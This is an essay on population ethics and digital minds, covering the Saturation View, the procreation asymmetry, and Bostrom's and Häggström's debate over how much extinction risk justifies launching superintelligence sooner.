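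MacAskill calls a view formally welfarist if it depends only on welfare levels. Such a view can't give weight to variety. Suppose a data centre can run a million minds. The best design would have welfare 100, and thousands of very different designs would have welfare 99. On the total view, we should run a million copies of the best design and none of the others. This choice has hardly arisen so far because nobody could copy a person, but it would arise constantly with digital minds.

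MacAskill argues for the value of variety mainly from the choices we would make within a single life. If you could live for an extremely long time, you would probably choose many kinds of wonderful experience over repeating the best one forever, even if you were guaranteed never to be bored. Some readers of Forethought's announcement thought nobody could properly imagine this guarantee. If we still picture the copies getting bored, we count the harm of repetition twice, because their stated welfare already includes it.

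The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from the variety. *The Reified Referent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second gets a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. The massage and the meals are all equally enjoyable, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, and it is hard to see how the world with more variety could be better.

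In Forethought's replies of May 2026, MacAskill accepts that his view violates Pareto, but notes that anyone who thinks art or nature has value of its own must also reject the strict principle. He also repeats the comparison with a single life, since utilitarians have often held that the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental. The comparison seems weak, because a person with a varied life lives all of it, while nobody lives in both sealed rooms. But *The Reified Referent* concedes that this objection may prove too much. Nobody in a sealed room feels inequality or experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either, yet many people think these matter.

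### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View starts from a map of possible types of experience, with similar types close together. An experience's type depends on what it is like, such as whether it is joyful or calm, simple or complex, but not on its level of welfare. Each good experience adds intensity at its own point on the map and at nearby points. Value rises with intensity but levels off towards a ceiling, so an experience adds less when there are already many like it. The value of a world is the total value of the good across the whole map, minus a similar sum for the bad.

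The draft includes a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer squares are for experiences with a welfare of at least 0.01, or at most −0.01, and the centre is for those nearer to zero. An experience in an outer square spreads its welfare equally over that square and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. An experience in the centre affects only the centre. An intensity of x in a square has a value of x / (x + 1), so an intensity of 1 has a value of 0.5, an intensity of 3 has a value of 0.75, and no intensity has a value as high as 1.

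MacAskill's example has two "red" experiences with welfare levels of 3 and 5, a "purple" one at 6, and a "turquoise" one at −4. Red and turquoise are in corners, and purple is next to red, in the middle of a side.

| Type | Total welfare | Squares reached | Intensity in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Purple | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Turquoise | −4 | 4 | 1, on the negative side |

Purple reaches all four of red's squares, so those have a positive intensity of 3, and two other squares have an intensity of 1. The good experiences are worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The bad experience subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the total value is 2.

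Eight more units of red would add only about 0.33, while eight units of good experience in either corner on the side opposite red and purple would add at least 1.5. No number of copies of a single type can be worth more than 6, but a world with plenty of every type is worth nearly 9.

MacAskill stresses that copies have value. On the Saturation View, unlike under Unification, a second copy of a blissful mind is worth almost as much as the first. The value of each additional copy falls only gradually, and it falls just as fast if the copy has one thought changed.

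### How it blocks the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, 22 million minds at welfare 0.005 are better than 1,000 minds at 100. In the toy version, the 22 million minds can fill only the centre square, so together they are worth less than 1. The 1,000 minds are worth almost 4 or almost 6, depending on which square they are in, even if they are all copies.

The mere addition argument therefore fails at its second step. The first step, adding faint lives to a world of excellent ones, makes it slightly better. The second step makes everyone equal at a low level of welfare, so the excellent types of experience disappear, and this loss can outweigh the gains in equality and total welfare. MacAskill accepts that a more equal world with a higher average is better, but only if the same individuals have the same types of experience in both.

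The ceiling also limits reckless gambling. On the total view, a tiny chance of a large enough population can be better than a guaranteed very good outcome. In the toy version, every world is worth less than 9, so someone who is sure of a world worth 6 should not risk getting nothing unless the chance of a better world is over two thirds.

The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good experiences occupy a small part of the map. If they could be as varied as excellent ones, enough of them could fill the whole map and the conclusion would return, as one commenter on Forethought's replies pointed out. A reader of the original announcement called the restriction an ad hoc patch. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, may not come in barely good forms. But a life can contain both great insight and great misery and be barely worth living overall. If the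 view applies to experiences, as MacAskill prefers, enough of these "rollercoaster" lives will be better than a smaller population of excellent ones, which he says he doesn't find repugnant.

His other answer is that the map is part of the moral theory. We should draw it to reflect the variety we think worth having, and the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that barely good lives have little of that variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that theorists who draw the map to fit their intuitions will get whatever results they want. The essay also argues, following John Stuart Mill, that variety matters because people discover what is worth valuing by living in different ways, so nobody could draw the map in advance.

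Fitting a theory to our judgements about cases is normal in ethics, and Hong does the same with groups. But MacAskill designed the map to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so the fact that it does isn't much evidence for his view. Better evidence is that a ceiling on the value of similar experiences, which has some appeal of its own, also helps with gambling.

### Cheap suffering and worthless happiness

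MacAskill thinks the most serious problem concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering also levels off as more of the same kind is added, further torture hardly matters in a world that already has enough of it. Suppose the toy world contains no good experiences, and so much torture of one type that the negative intensity in four squares is 1,000. Adding another victim at −4 lowers the world's value by about 0.000004. Adding a faint pleasure at 0.001 raises it by about 0.001, or 250 times as much. On this view, it would be better to add both the victim and the pleasure than to add neither.

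It makes no difference to the victim how many others have suffered in the same way. A commenter on the replies noted that a view that values variety may also understate how bad factory farming is, if the animals have less varied experiences than we do. Digital minds would be an even more extreme case, because the view implies that if a company were already running a vast number of copies of one distressed mind, adding more would be hardly any worse.

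If we instead let suffering add up without limit, a tiny chance of enough extra suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia, and the ceiling was meant partly to avoid results like this. But MacAskill argues that any view with a limit on badness also faces a problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains enormous suffering. One option would create a barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If existing suffering has brought the world close enough to the limit, maximising expected value means taking this option. He is right that other views share this problem, but that doesn't make it easier to accept.

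Some readers also doubted that a variety of tortures is worse than the same amount of one torture. MacAskill replied in May that we could treat all suffering as a single type. But this would seem to make it more common for a victim's suffering to add little to the total badness, since each victim's pain would count as similar to everyone else's.

The value of happiness levels off in the same way, so a deep and joyful life adds almost nothing to the value of the world if enough similar lives exist elsewhere. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* explains that any view that isn't separable is vulnerable to objections like Parfit's about ancient Egypt. One reader added that distant aliens might have experiences like ours and we could never find out, so we could be badly wrong about how much our own lives matter. In an infinite universe, the value of every type of experience may already have reached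 its limit. MacAskill suggests that infinitely small differences in value could then still separate better choices from worse ones.

MacAskill also replies that each experience should affect only a minute part of the map, and that the levelling-off should start late. One of his formulas departs from simple addition by only about one part in 10,000 when value is halfway to its ceiling. Ancient Egyptians would then not noticeably affect our choices, and the view would closely match the total view until there were astronomical numbers of near-copies. This answers the objection as it applies to everyday choices. But as the same reader observed, the Repugnant Conclusion also involves astronomical numbers, so he can't treat such cases as decisive against the total view but unimportant for his own.

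### Whether variety protects humans

Because the Saturation View closely matches the total view for small populations, it favours the digital minds in the replacement case. With only 100 humans and 1,000 digital minds, no part of the map would be near its ceiling.

On a view that values variety, humans might do better in a future with enormous populations, where more of the same digital minds would add little and human experiences would add something different. But the view values experiences for what they are like, regardless of who has them. If an emulation could fall in love or enjoy a bike ride exactly as we do, its experiences would count as the same kind as ours, perhaps using a fraction of the resources. The view would then give us a reason to keep human-like experiences in the world, but not to keep humans themselves. MacAskill adds that even a happy and diverse future might achieve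 only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human-inspired, because it would leave out AI and alien forms of life.

Hong's view seems more promising for humans, since it reserves something for them as a group. But it isn't clear who belongs to the group. An emulation that got only twice as much welfare from its electricity as a human does would hardly be a super-beneficiary, so it might count as part of the human group. Hong adds up welfare within each group, so the human group's whole share should then go to emulations, and the group would count as better off with no biological humans left.

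## Why possible suffering may count when possible happiness does not

A problem for the Saturation View is that it gives less and less weight to further suffering. Many people tend to think instead that a possible mind's misery counts in full, while its happiness gives nobody a reason to create it. Nearly everyone would say that a lab has a strong reason not to create a digital mind that would spend its whole existence in agony, but most would say that the lab may choose whether to create one that would love its life.

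Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends it, arguing that expected misery is a strong moral reason against creating someone, while expected happiness alone is no moral reason to create them. He then argues for a matching claim about value, that a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy one doesn't make it better.

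Ordinary practice fits the asymmetry. Frick quotes Broome's observation that when deciding whether a safer road is worth the money, nobody counts the descendants of the people it would save, even though those descendants together may enjoy far more welfare than the people saved.

Frick points out that this asymmetry can't be fully explained by the claim that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem just as strong as our reasons against making an existing life miserable, but our reasons to benefit people seem not to apply when the benefit is existence itself. We still need to explain why it matters so much whether a person already exists when their happiness is at stake, but so little when the stake is their misery.

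### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks it is a mistake to treat happiness as something to produce as much of as possible. We don't treat other values this way. Justice matters, but nobody has a reason to create extra people so that they can treat one another justly. Narveson had already pointed out that a duty to keep promises is no reason to make them. Frick adds that being unable to keep a promise is a reason not to make it, and he builds a theory on the comparison between making promises and creating people.

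In Frick's view, a person's happiness matters because the person does, and a person matters because of characteristics such as the ability to choose ends and respond to reasons. Someone who never exists has no characteristics. So if the lab doesn't create the happy mind, there is nobody whose lack of happiness should concern us. Frick infers that the lab had no reason to create the mind, since ignoring a real reason would have been a matter of concern.

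This makes the other half of the asymmetry harder to explain. If our reasons depend on the mind's existence, it is not obvious how the lab can have a reason not to create a mind that does not exist yet. Frick gives the example of someone thinking of climbing Everest, who will need a working oxygen mask on the mountain but not at home. Not having a mask gives them a reason not to climb, although having one would not give them a reason to go. Similarly, anyone who creates a mind becomes subject to the standard that its life should be worth living.

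Frick says that, even before creating a mind, the lab has a reason to make a whole conditional true: if it creates a mind, the mind's life is worth living. A reason that the lab acquired only after creating a mind would come too late to count against creating one that was bound to be miserable. The lab can comply by creating nobody or, if a good life is possible, by creating a mind and giving it one. If a good life is impossible, creating nobody is the only way to comply, so the lab has a reason not to create the mind.

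Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. Frick admits that his notion of a standard has the asymmetry built in, so it can't prove that possible happiness gives no reason to create a mind. That claim depends on his argument about people who never exist, and the last step of that argument looks weak. Someone can agree that there is nothing to regret in a world without the happy mind and still think a world with it would be better. The reason to create the mind would then come from the good in the world that contains it, and wouldn't require anything bad in the alternative.

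Frick's restatement of the theory, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), has attracted similar criticism. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern people. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that acting for people's sake doesn't imply that we have no reason to create them. But *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) offers another explanation of the asymmetry, so the asymmetry could hold even if Frick's explanation is wrong.

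### A thousand minds, ten of them miserable

So far the lab has known how one mind's life would go. Suppose instead that it can create 1,000 minds, of which 990 will each have welfare 100 and ten will each have welfare −100. The happy minds' welfare adds up to 99,000 and the miserable minds' to −1,000, so creating all of them is a gain of 98,000 on the total view.

Under a strict asymmetry, the loss of 1,000 counts and the gain of 99,000 does not, so the lab must not create the minds. Under an offsetting version, happiness counts only by cancelling misery. The gain cancels the loss of 1,000, and the remaining 98,000 gives the lab no reason to go ahead, so the lab may create the minds or not.

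In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer helps explain this difference by distinguishing reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit us to. If I would lose a leg rescuing a stranger, that loss permits me not to attempt the rescue, but I would do nothing wrong by going ahead. Pummer holds that the suffering in a new life gives a requiring reason against creating it, while the happiness in it gives only a permitting reason in favour.

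Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, distinguishes two kinds of offsetting view. On a "hard" view, happiness in new lives can cancel misery in new lives but can't make up for losses to people who exist anyway. On a "soft" view, it can do both. If creating the 1,000 minds also leaves the living humans 50 units worse off, as in costly creation, the new minds' happiness can make up for that loss only on the soft view.

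| View | Humans lose nothing | Humans lose 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +98,000: create them | +97,950: create them |
| Strict asymmetry | −1,000: don't | −1,050: don't |
| Hard offsetting | 0: either is permissible | −50: don't |
| Soft offsetting | 0: either is permissible | 0: either is permissible |

Thomas doesn't choose between hard and soft views, though he finds it puzzling that new happiness could justify creating someone miserable but not imposing a small loss on someone alive. A defender of the hard view might answer that living people already have claims on us, but the ten miserable minds will have much stronger claims once they exist.

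One could also give new happiness a little weight as a reason, and in this example very little is enough. If a unit of happiness in a new life counted a fiftieth as much as a unit of misery, the 990 happy minds would still count for 1,980 against 1,000, and the lab would have a reason to create them.

### What Thomas shows about risk

Nobody who has a child knows how its life will go. Thomas imagines a possible person, Eve, whose welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 in the very unlikely event that it lands on its edge. If we should minimise expected harm, we shouldn't create her, because existing carries a tiny risk of harm and not existing carries none. Thomas thinks this can't be right, and suggests that it is permissible to create people whose lives will be good in expectation and wrong to create those whose lives will be bad in expectation.

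Suppose, in line with that modest claim about risk, that a lab may create one mind with a 99% chance of welfare 100 and a 1% chance of −100. Now suppose it gives 1,000 minds the same gamble, but exactly ten of them, picked at random, will have welfare −100. Each mind has the same prospects as the single mind, so it seems that the lab may create all of them. But the outcome is certain to include 990 minds with welfare 100 and ten with −100. If it doesn't matter which ten are miserable, this is no different from the original example, so anyone who permits the gamble with one mind should also permit creating the 1,000.

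The argument relies on three principles: only each individual's own prospects matter; in any outcome, it matters how many people fare in each way, but not who they are; and multiplying the number of people in the same position makes no difference. Thomas proves that, given these principles and some technical conditions, a theory's verdicts about gambles with one person are enough to determine its verdicts about every other choice, and so are its verdicts about choices without risk.

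The total view and the view that minimises expected harm both satisfy the principles, so the proof doesn't show that offsetting is correct. Someone who is sure that creating ten tormented minds is wrong can start from that judgement and conclude that the 1% gamble is wrong too. But most people are more confident that parents may take small risks than they are about any case with 1,000 minds, so the argument supports offsetting.

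Like the constituency principle, asymmetric views tend to go round in circles when there are several options. Thomas's example has three:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Never exists | Never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On a hard view, option 2 beats option 1 because Adam gains 5. Option 3 beats option 2 because the three of them gain 30 overall. But option 1 beats option 3, because Adam is better off by 5 and the others have no claim to exist. Thomas borrows a remedy from the theory of elections, where majorities can form the same kind of cycle. A chain of reasons is as strong as its weakest link, and we reject an option if some chain leading away from it is stronger than every chain leading back. A reason of strength 30 leads from option 2 to option 3. The chain back goes through option 1, and each of its links has strength 5. We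 therefore reject option 2, and either of the others is permissible.

### Whether nearly all procreation becomes wrong

The main objection to a strict asymmetry is that it seems to make almost all procreation wrong, whether the children are human or digital. On this view, pain counts against creating people and pleasure never counts in favour. But every life contains some pain, and any large group of new lives will include some that aren't worth living.

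Frick replies to the part of the objection about pain within a life. He imagines a professional tennis player who would be embarrassed to lose to an amateur but would win no glory by beating one. The professional needn't refuse to play just because he will lose some points. Only losing the match would embarrass him, and the points he wins make up for the ones he loses. Likewise, the good things in a life can cancel the bad ones without being a reason to create that life. The philosopher Jeff McMahan worried that it is ad hoc to let good things cancel bad ones while denying that good things are reasons in their own right. Frick answers that this follows from his theory of conditional reasons, so his reply depends on that theory.

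Seana Shiffrin argues that we may break an unconscious driver's arm to pull her from a burning car, but we may not injure people without their consent just to make them richer. In her example, a man drops gold bars on an island, and a bar worth $5 million breaks someone's arm. Creating a child seems more like dropping the gold, because the child wasn't in any trouble beforehand. Frick thinks what matters is whether the victim could consent. The islanders could, but the unconscious driver couldn't, and nobody can consent to being created. Emulations may be a partial exception, since an engineer could at least ask the person whose brain is to be copied.

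None of this solves the problem of the ten miserable minds. The professional's good points make up for his bad ones because they belong to the same match, but the 990 happy lives do not benefit the other ten. Offsetting views avoid the objection by letting happiness in one life cancel misery in another. But if 500 of the minds had welfare 100 and 500 had −100, the sum would be zero and these views would still allow the lab to go ahead, which is very hard to accept. A defender could give misery more weight. If it counted fifty times as much as happiness, the lab could create the minds if ten of them would be miserable, but not if twenty would be.

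Another reply is that reasons other than the new people's welfare, such as the parents' wish for a family, can justify having children even on a strict view. This is plausible for a single couple, but Thomas doubts that such reasons could outweigh the misery in trillions of future lives if we had to ignore the happiness in them.

A few people accept the conclusion or come close to it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy organisation, describes views on which no good can make up for suffering as bad as torture, and others on which good things matter only because they relieve some burden. Because these views don't depend on any puzzle about non-existence, they also apply to existing people. Defenders must therefore say that no amount of happiness could make it worth exposing someone alive today to a tiny risk of torture.

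### Why copying raises the stakes

Each human child is a new combination of genes and circumstances, so one child's bad luck usually doesn't extend to the others. If each of 1,000 births independently carries a 1% risk of a miserable life, about ten children will be miserable. If a company instead runs 1,000 minds on one design that has a 1% chance of being bad, most likely none will be miserable, but there is a 1% chance that all will be. The expected misery is the same. Thomas's principles treat the two cases alike, because each individual's prospects are the same in both. Someone who thinks the single design is worse has to reject his claim that only individual prospects matter.

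Copying can also make creation safer. A lab could run one mind, see how it fares, and copy it only if its life is good, which no parent can do. But the lab must be able to tell whether the mind's life is good, and must care. Harris and Anthis cite several writers, including Brian Tomasik and Lukas Gloor, who argue that neglecting sentient programs inside a future superintelligent AI could lead to astronomical amounts of suffering. Harris and Anthis add that the artificial minds most at risk may not look or behave like people, and may have no bodies.

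Preventing this could require great sacrifices from living humans. In the four cases, 100 humans at welfare 1 have 100 units between them, and one mind at −100 would cancel that total. Suppose a company is about to run 1,000 copies of such a mind, and that each copy's misery counts separately. The humans can stop it only by giving up everything that makes their lives better than nothing. They would lose 100 units and prevent 100,000 units of misery. As far as welfare is concerned, they ought to do so on the strict, hard and soft views, as on the total view. If the company were also going to run enough happy minds, offsetting views would no longer require the sacrifice, but a strict view still would.

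Thomas reaches a similar result about the distant future. He supposes that people alive now could make a certain sacrifice to remove a small risk of extinction, or the same sacrifice to remove an equal risk of a "drab" future. The drab future would contain 10^20 people, some with good lives and some with bad ones, whose lives are barely worth living on average. He assumes that the expected misery in the bad lives is greater than the sacrifice. He tests four asymmetric views, a hard and a soft version of each of two answers to the non-identity problem. None requires people to make the sacrifice to prevent extinction, but all four imply that doing nothing is wrong when both options are available. One variant of a hard view gives the opposite answer, and he tentatively rejects it. Thomas finds the agreement surprising, since none of these views implies a duty to create happy people.

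To settle the dispute, philosophers would have to establish whether there can be a reason to bring about a good that nobody would miss, which Frick must deny, and whether one mind's happiness can make up for another's misery. The second question matters more to a lab deciding whether to create 1,000 minds, because strict and offsetting views disagree about what the lab may do, though both deny that it has to create anyone. Surveys of how people weigh misery against happiness can show how common each judgement is, but not which is correct. The disagreement might become less urgent if designers could build minds with no real chance of a bad life, because even a strict asymmetry would then allow a lab to create as many as it liked, provided nobody else was made worse off.

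## What the views imply for people alive now: the risk and timing of superintelligence

Whether possible minds count also affects how much risk of human extinction people today should accept to get superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) sooner. It might cure diseases and reverse ageing, or it might kill everyone. Waiting would give researchers time to make it safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived much longer if superintelligence had come earlier.

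### Why the total view favours safety over speed

Delay looks extremely bad on the total view. *Astronomical waste* estimates that settling our supercluster one second sooner would add about 10^29 digital lives. But Bostrom argues in the paper that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would prevent only those that would have been lived during it.

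He concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't spell out the arithmetic. Suppose that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could last a billion years, with about the same amount of welfare each year. Losing one percentage point of the chance of this future is at least as bad as losing 1% of its length, which is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figure is higher. It is also higher if survival is uncertain to begin with. For example, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% would be worth a delay of almost 20 million years, because a delay loses nothing if we go extinct anyway. Any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

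A larger possible population makes extinction and delay worse in the same proportion, so the number of possible lives doesn't affect how the two compare. The argument therefore works as well for biological humans as for digital minds. It requires only that possible lives count and that the future could be very long.

But waiting has its own risks, such as war or an engineered pandemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these against the risk from AI. Roughly, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that something else destroys humanity that year. If other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity should keep waiting while each year lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.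 Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely.

### Why speed matters if only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only for its effect on the lives of actual people. If nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. In 2003, Bostrom thought this would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, very important but not more important than everything else combined.

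He also thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some living people will see that future below 1%, and the benefit to them could be enormous. They can receive it only if humanity survives and they live until the technology arrives. On the total view, safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age first.

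Bostrom (2026) tries to quantify this balance in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only people who already exist, as presentists do, and sets aside digital minds with moral status. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a risky operation for severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive now will die fairly soon without superintelligence.

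Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, each person has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, which is an average of 42 years.

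Bostrom gets the rough figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. This is probably slightly too low, since people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. But the error hardly matters, because a figure of 50 years would still give a threshold of 96%.

The figure of 1,400 years matters much more. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom calls this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young adults. But no existing treatment comes anywhere near stopping ageing, so the figure depends on a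 forecast about medicine. If that forecast is too optimistic, the threshold changes as follows.

| What people get if superintelligence doesn't kill them | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% |

Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance of the promised lifespan would still gain life expectancy by accepting a one-in-five risk of extinction, so objecting that the lifespan is speculative is not enough.

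### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom next assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. While people wait, each has a constant yearly chance of dying, m₀, which is 1/40 or 2.5%. After a successful launch this falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. If r is the rate at which the risk from AI declines, life expectancy is highest when the launch happens as soon as that risk has fallen to

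p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

At this point, the benefit of a little more safety research equals the harm from the deaths that occur in the meantime. The table uses this formula to compare different starting risks.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
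| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is moderate. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, a long wait is pointless unless the starting risk is extremely high.

Bostrom then adds several complications. Without them, the best wait is about nine years in the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait rises to 11 years, because the centuries of extra life count for much less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to just under seven years.

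Additional years of life may also have diminishing returns. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses a formula, based on studies in health economics, in which twice as much life is only about 1.7 times as valuable. This brings the wait back up to a little over eight years.

Giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom considers the opposing idea that a life is complete after about seventy years. If so, the old would have little to gain and the young would have a lot to lose, so it would be best to wait much longer. But he suspects that this idea is attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more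 than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which the pace of safety research varies. Before a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, but afterwards they can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, safety work from that point removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for some weeks or months, then 25% for around a year, then 5% or 10%, and eventually 2%.

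The formula for p* shows why this makes a short pause worthwhile. At the 70% rate, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, whereas at the 5% rate the risk must be above 32%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be prepared to pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would often last months or a few years. If safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, developers should use the results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

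He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. It might drive the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What depends on the moral view and what depends on the facts

If possible people count, the main harm from waiting is the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity before superintelligence arrives, rather than the deaths of living people. The example below keeps the facts about AI the same and changes only the yearly harm from waiting. The risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The two rates of extinction from other causes are illustrations, not estimates.

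| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | Each has a 2.5% chance of dying | 9 years | 19% |
| Possible people too | A 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Possible people too | A 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 17 years | 9% |

The moral view therefore makes a large difference, but someone who thinks other causes have more than a 2% chance of destroying humanity each year would get much the same answer whichever view they held.

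The preference for speed also depends on giving possible people almost no weight. If each possible life counted for a billionth as much as the life of someone alive now, the 10^23 biological humans in Bostrom's cautious estimate would still count for as much as 100 trillion living people. A weak person-affecting view, which gives possible people some weight, will therefore usually have the same implication here as the total view. Some readers who welcomed Bostrom's paper think this is a reason to give possible people no weight, since even a tiny weight makes the interests of everyone now alive negligible by comparison.

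The result also depends on factual assumptions, and the least realistic is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. It gives people the right amount of remaining life on average, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If we use that rate in the formula, the best wait in the example rises from nine years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between nine and about 20 years. Even someone who counts only existing people should therefore be considerably more patient than the simple model suggests.

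Another factual question is whether people could live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In an online reply, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

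### A certain death for 97% of people

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out an uncomfortable implication. Suppose that launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is again 42 years, so the simple model gives this outcome the same value as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

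Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would increase. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were equally good. The killing would also leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians.

The first reply is fair, but the reader's point applies to the later models too. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to 32%. The other two replies are weaker. A company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. And if inequality is the problem, it is hard to see why it would be better for the survivors to die as well.

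The average also hides a conflict between young and old. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years, until the risk is 11%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way. With any single launch date, some people will therefore face more risk than is good for them and others will wait too long.

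Many people also care about others as much as themselves. Bostrom argues that this roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people would hurry for their parents' sake. This seems plausible for love between living relatives, but many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. If people would sacrifice even a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the best wait in the example rises from nine years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. Bostrom replied that a preference for humanity's survival belongs in a separate, impersonal analysis. In a note on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set that analysis aside because of length and might never do it.

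### Häggström on preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to Bostrom publishing this analysis first. Much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Haggstrom thinks that restricting the paper to existing people lets Bostrom encourage recklessness and then deny responsibility by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has said online that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth about ethics, and that examining the parts one at a time is useful.

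That is normal practice in philosophy, and the paper states its restriction clearly. But the comparison with surgery is easy to repeat without the restriction, and on the total view it is misleading, because a failed operation kills one patient, whereas human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Haggstrom also argues that the calculation ignores what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and thinks they would find it absurd to be asked. He considers it an unattractive kind of paternalism to impose such a gamble on people for their own good, even if they are confused about their own interests. Bostrom's evidence from elderly patients doesn't really meet this objection, because it shows that people near the end of life value the time they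 have left, not that they would risk it for another thousand years.

Haggstrom proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

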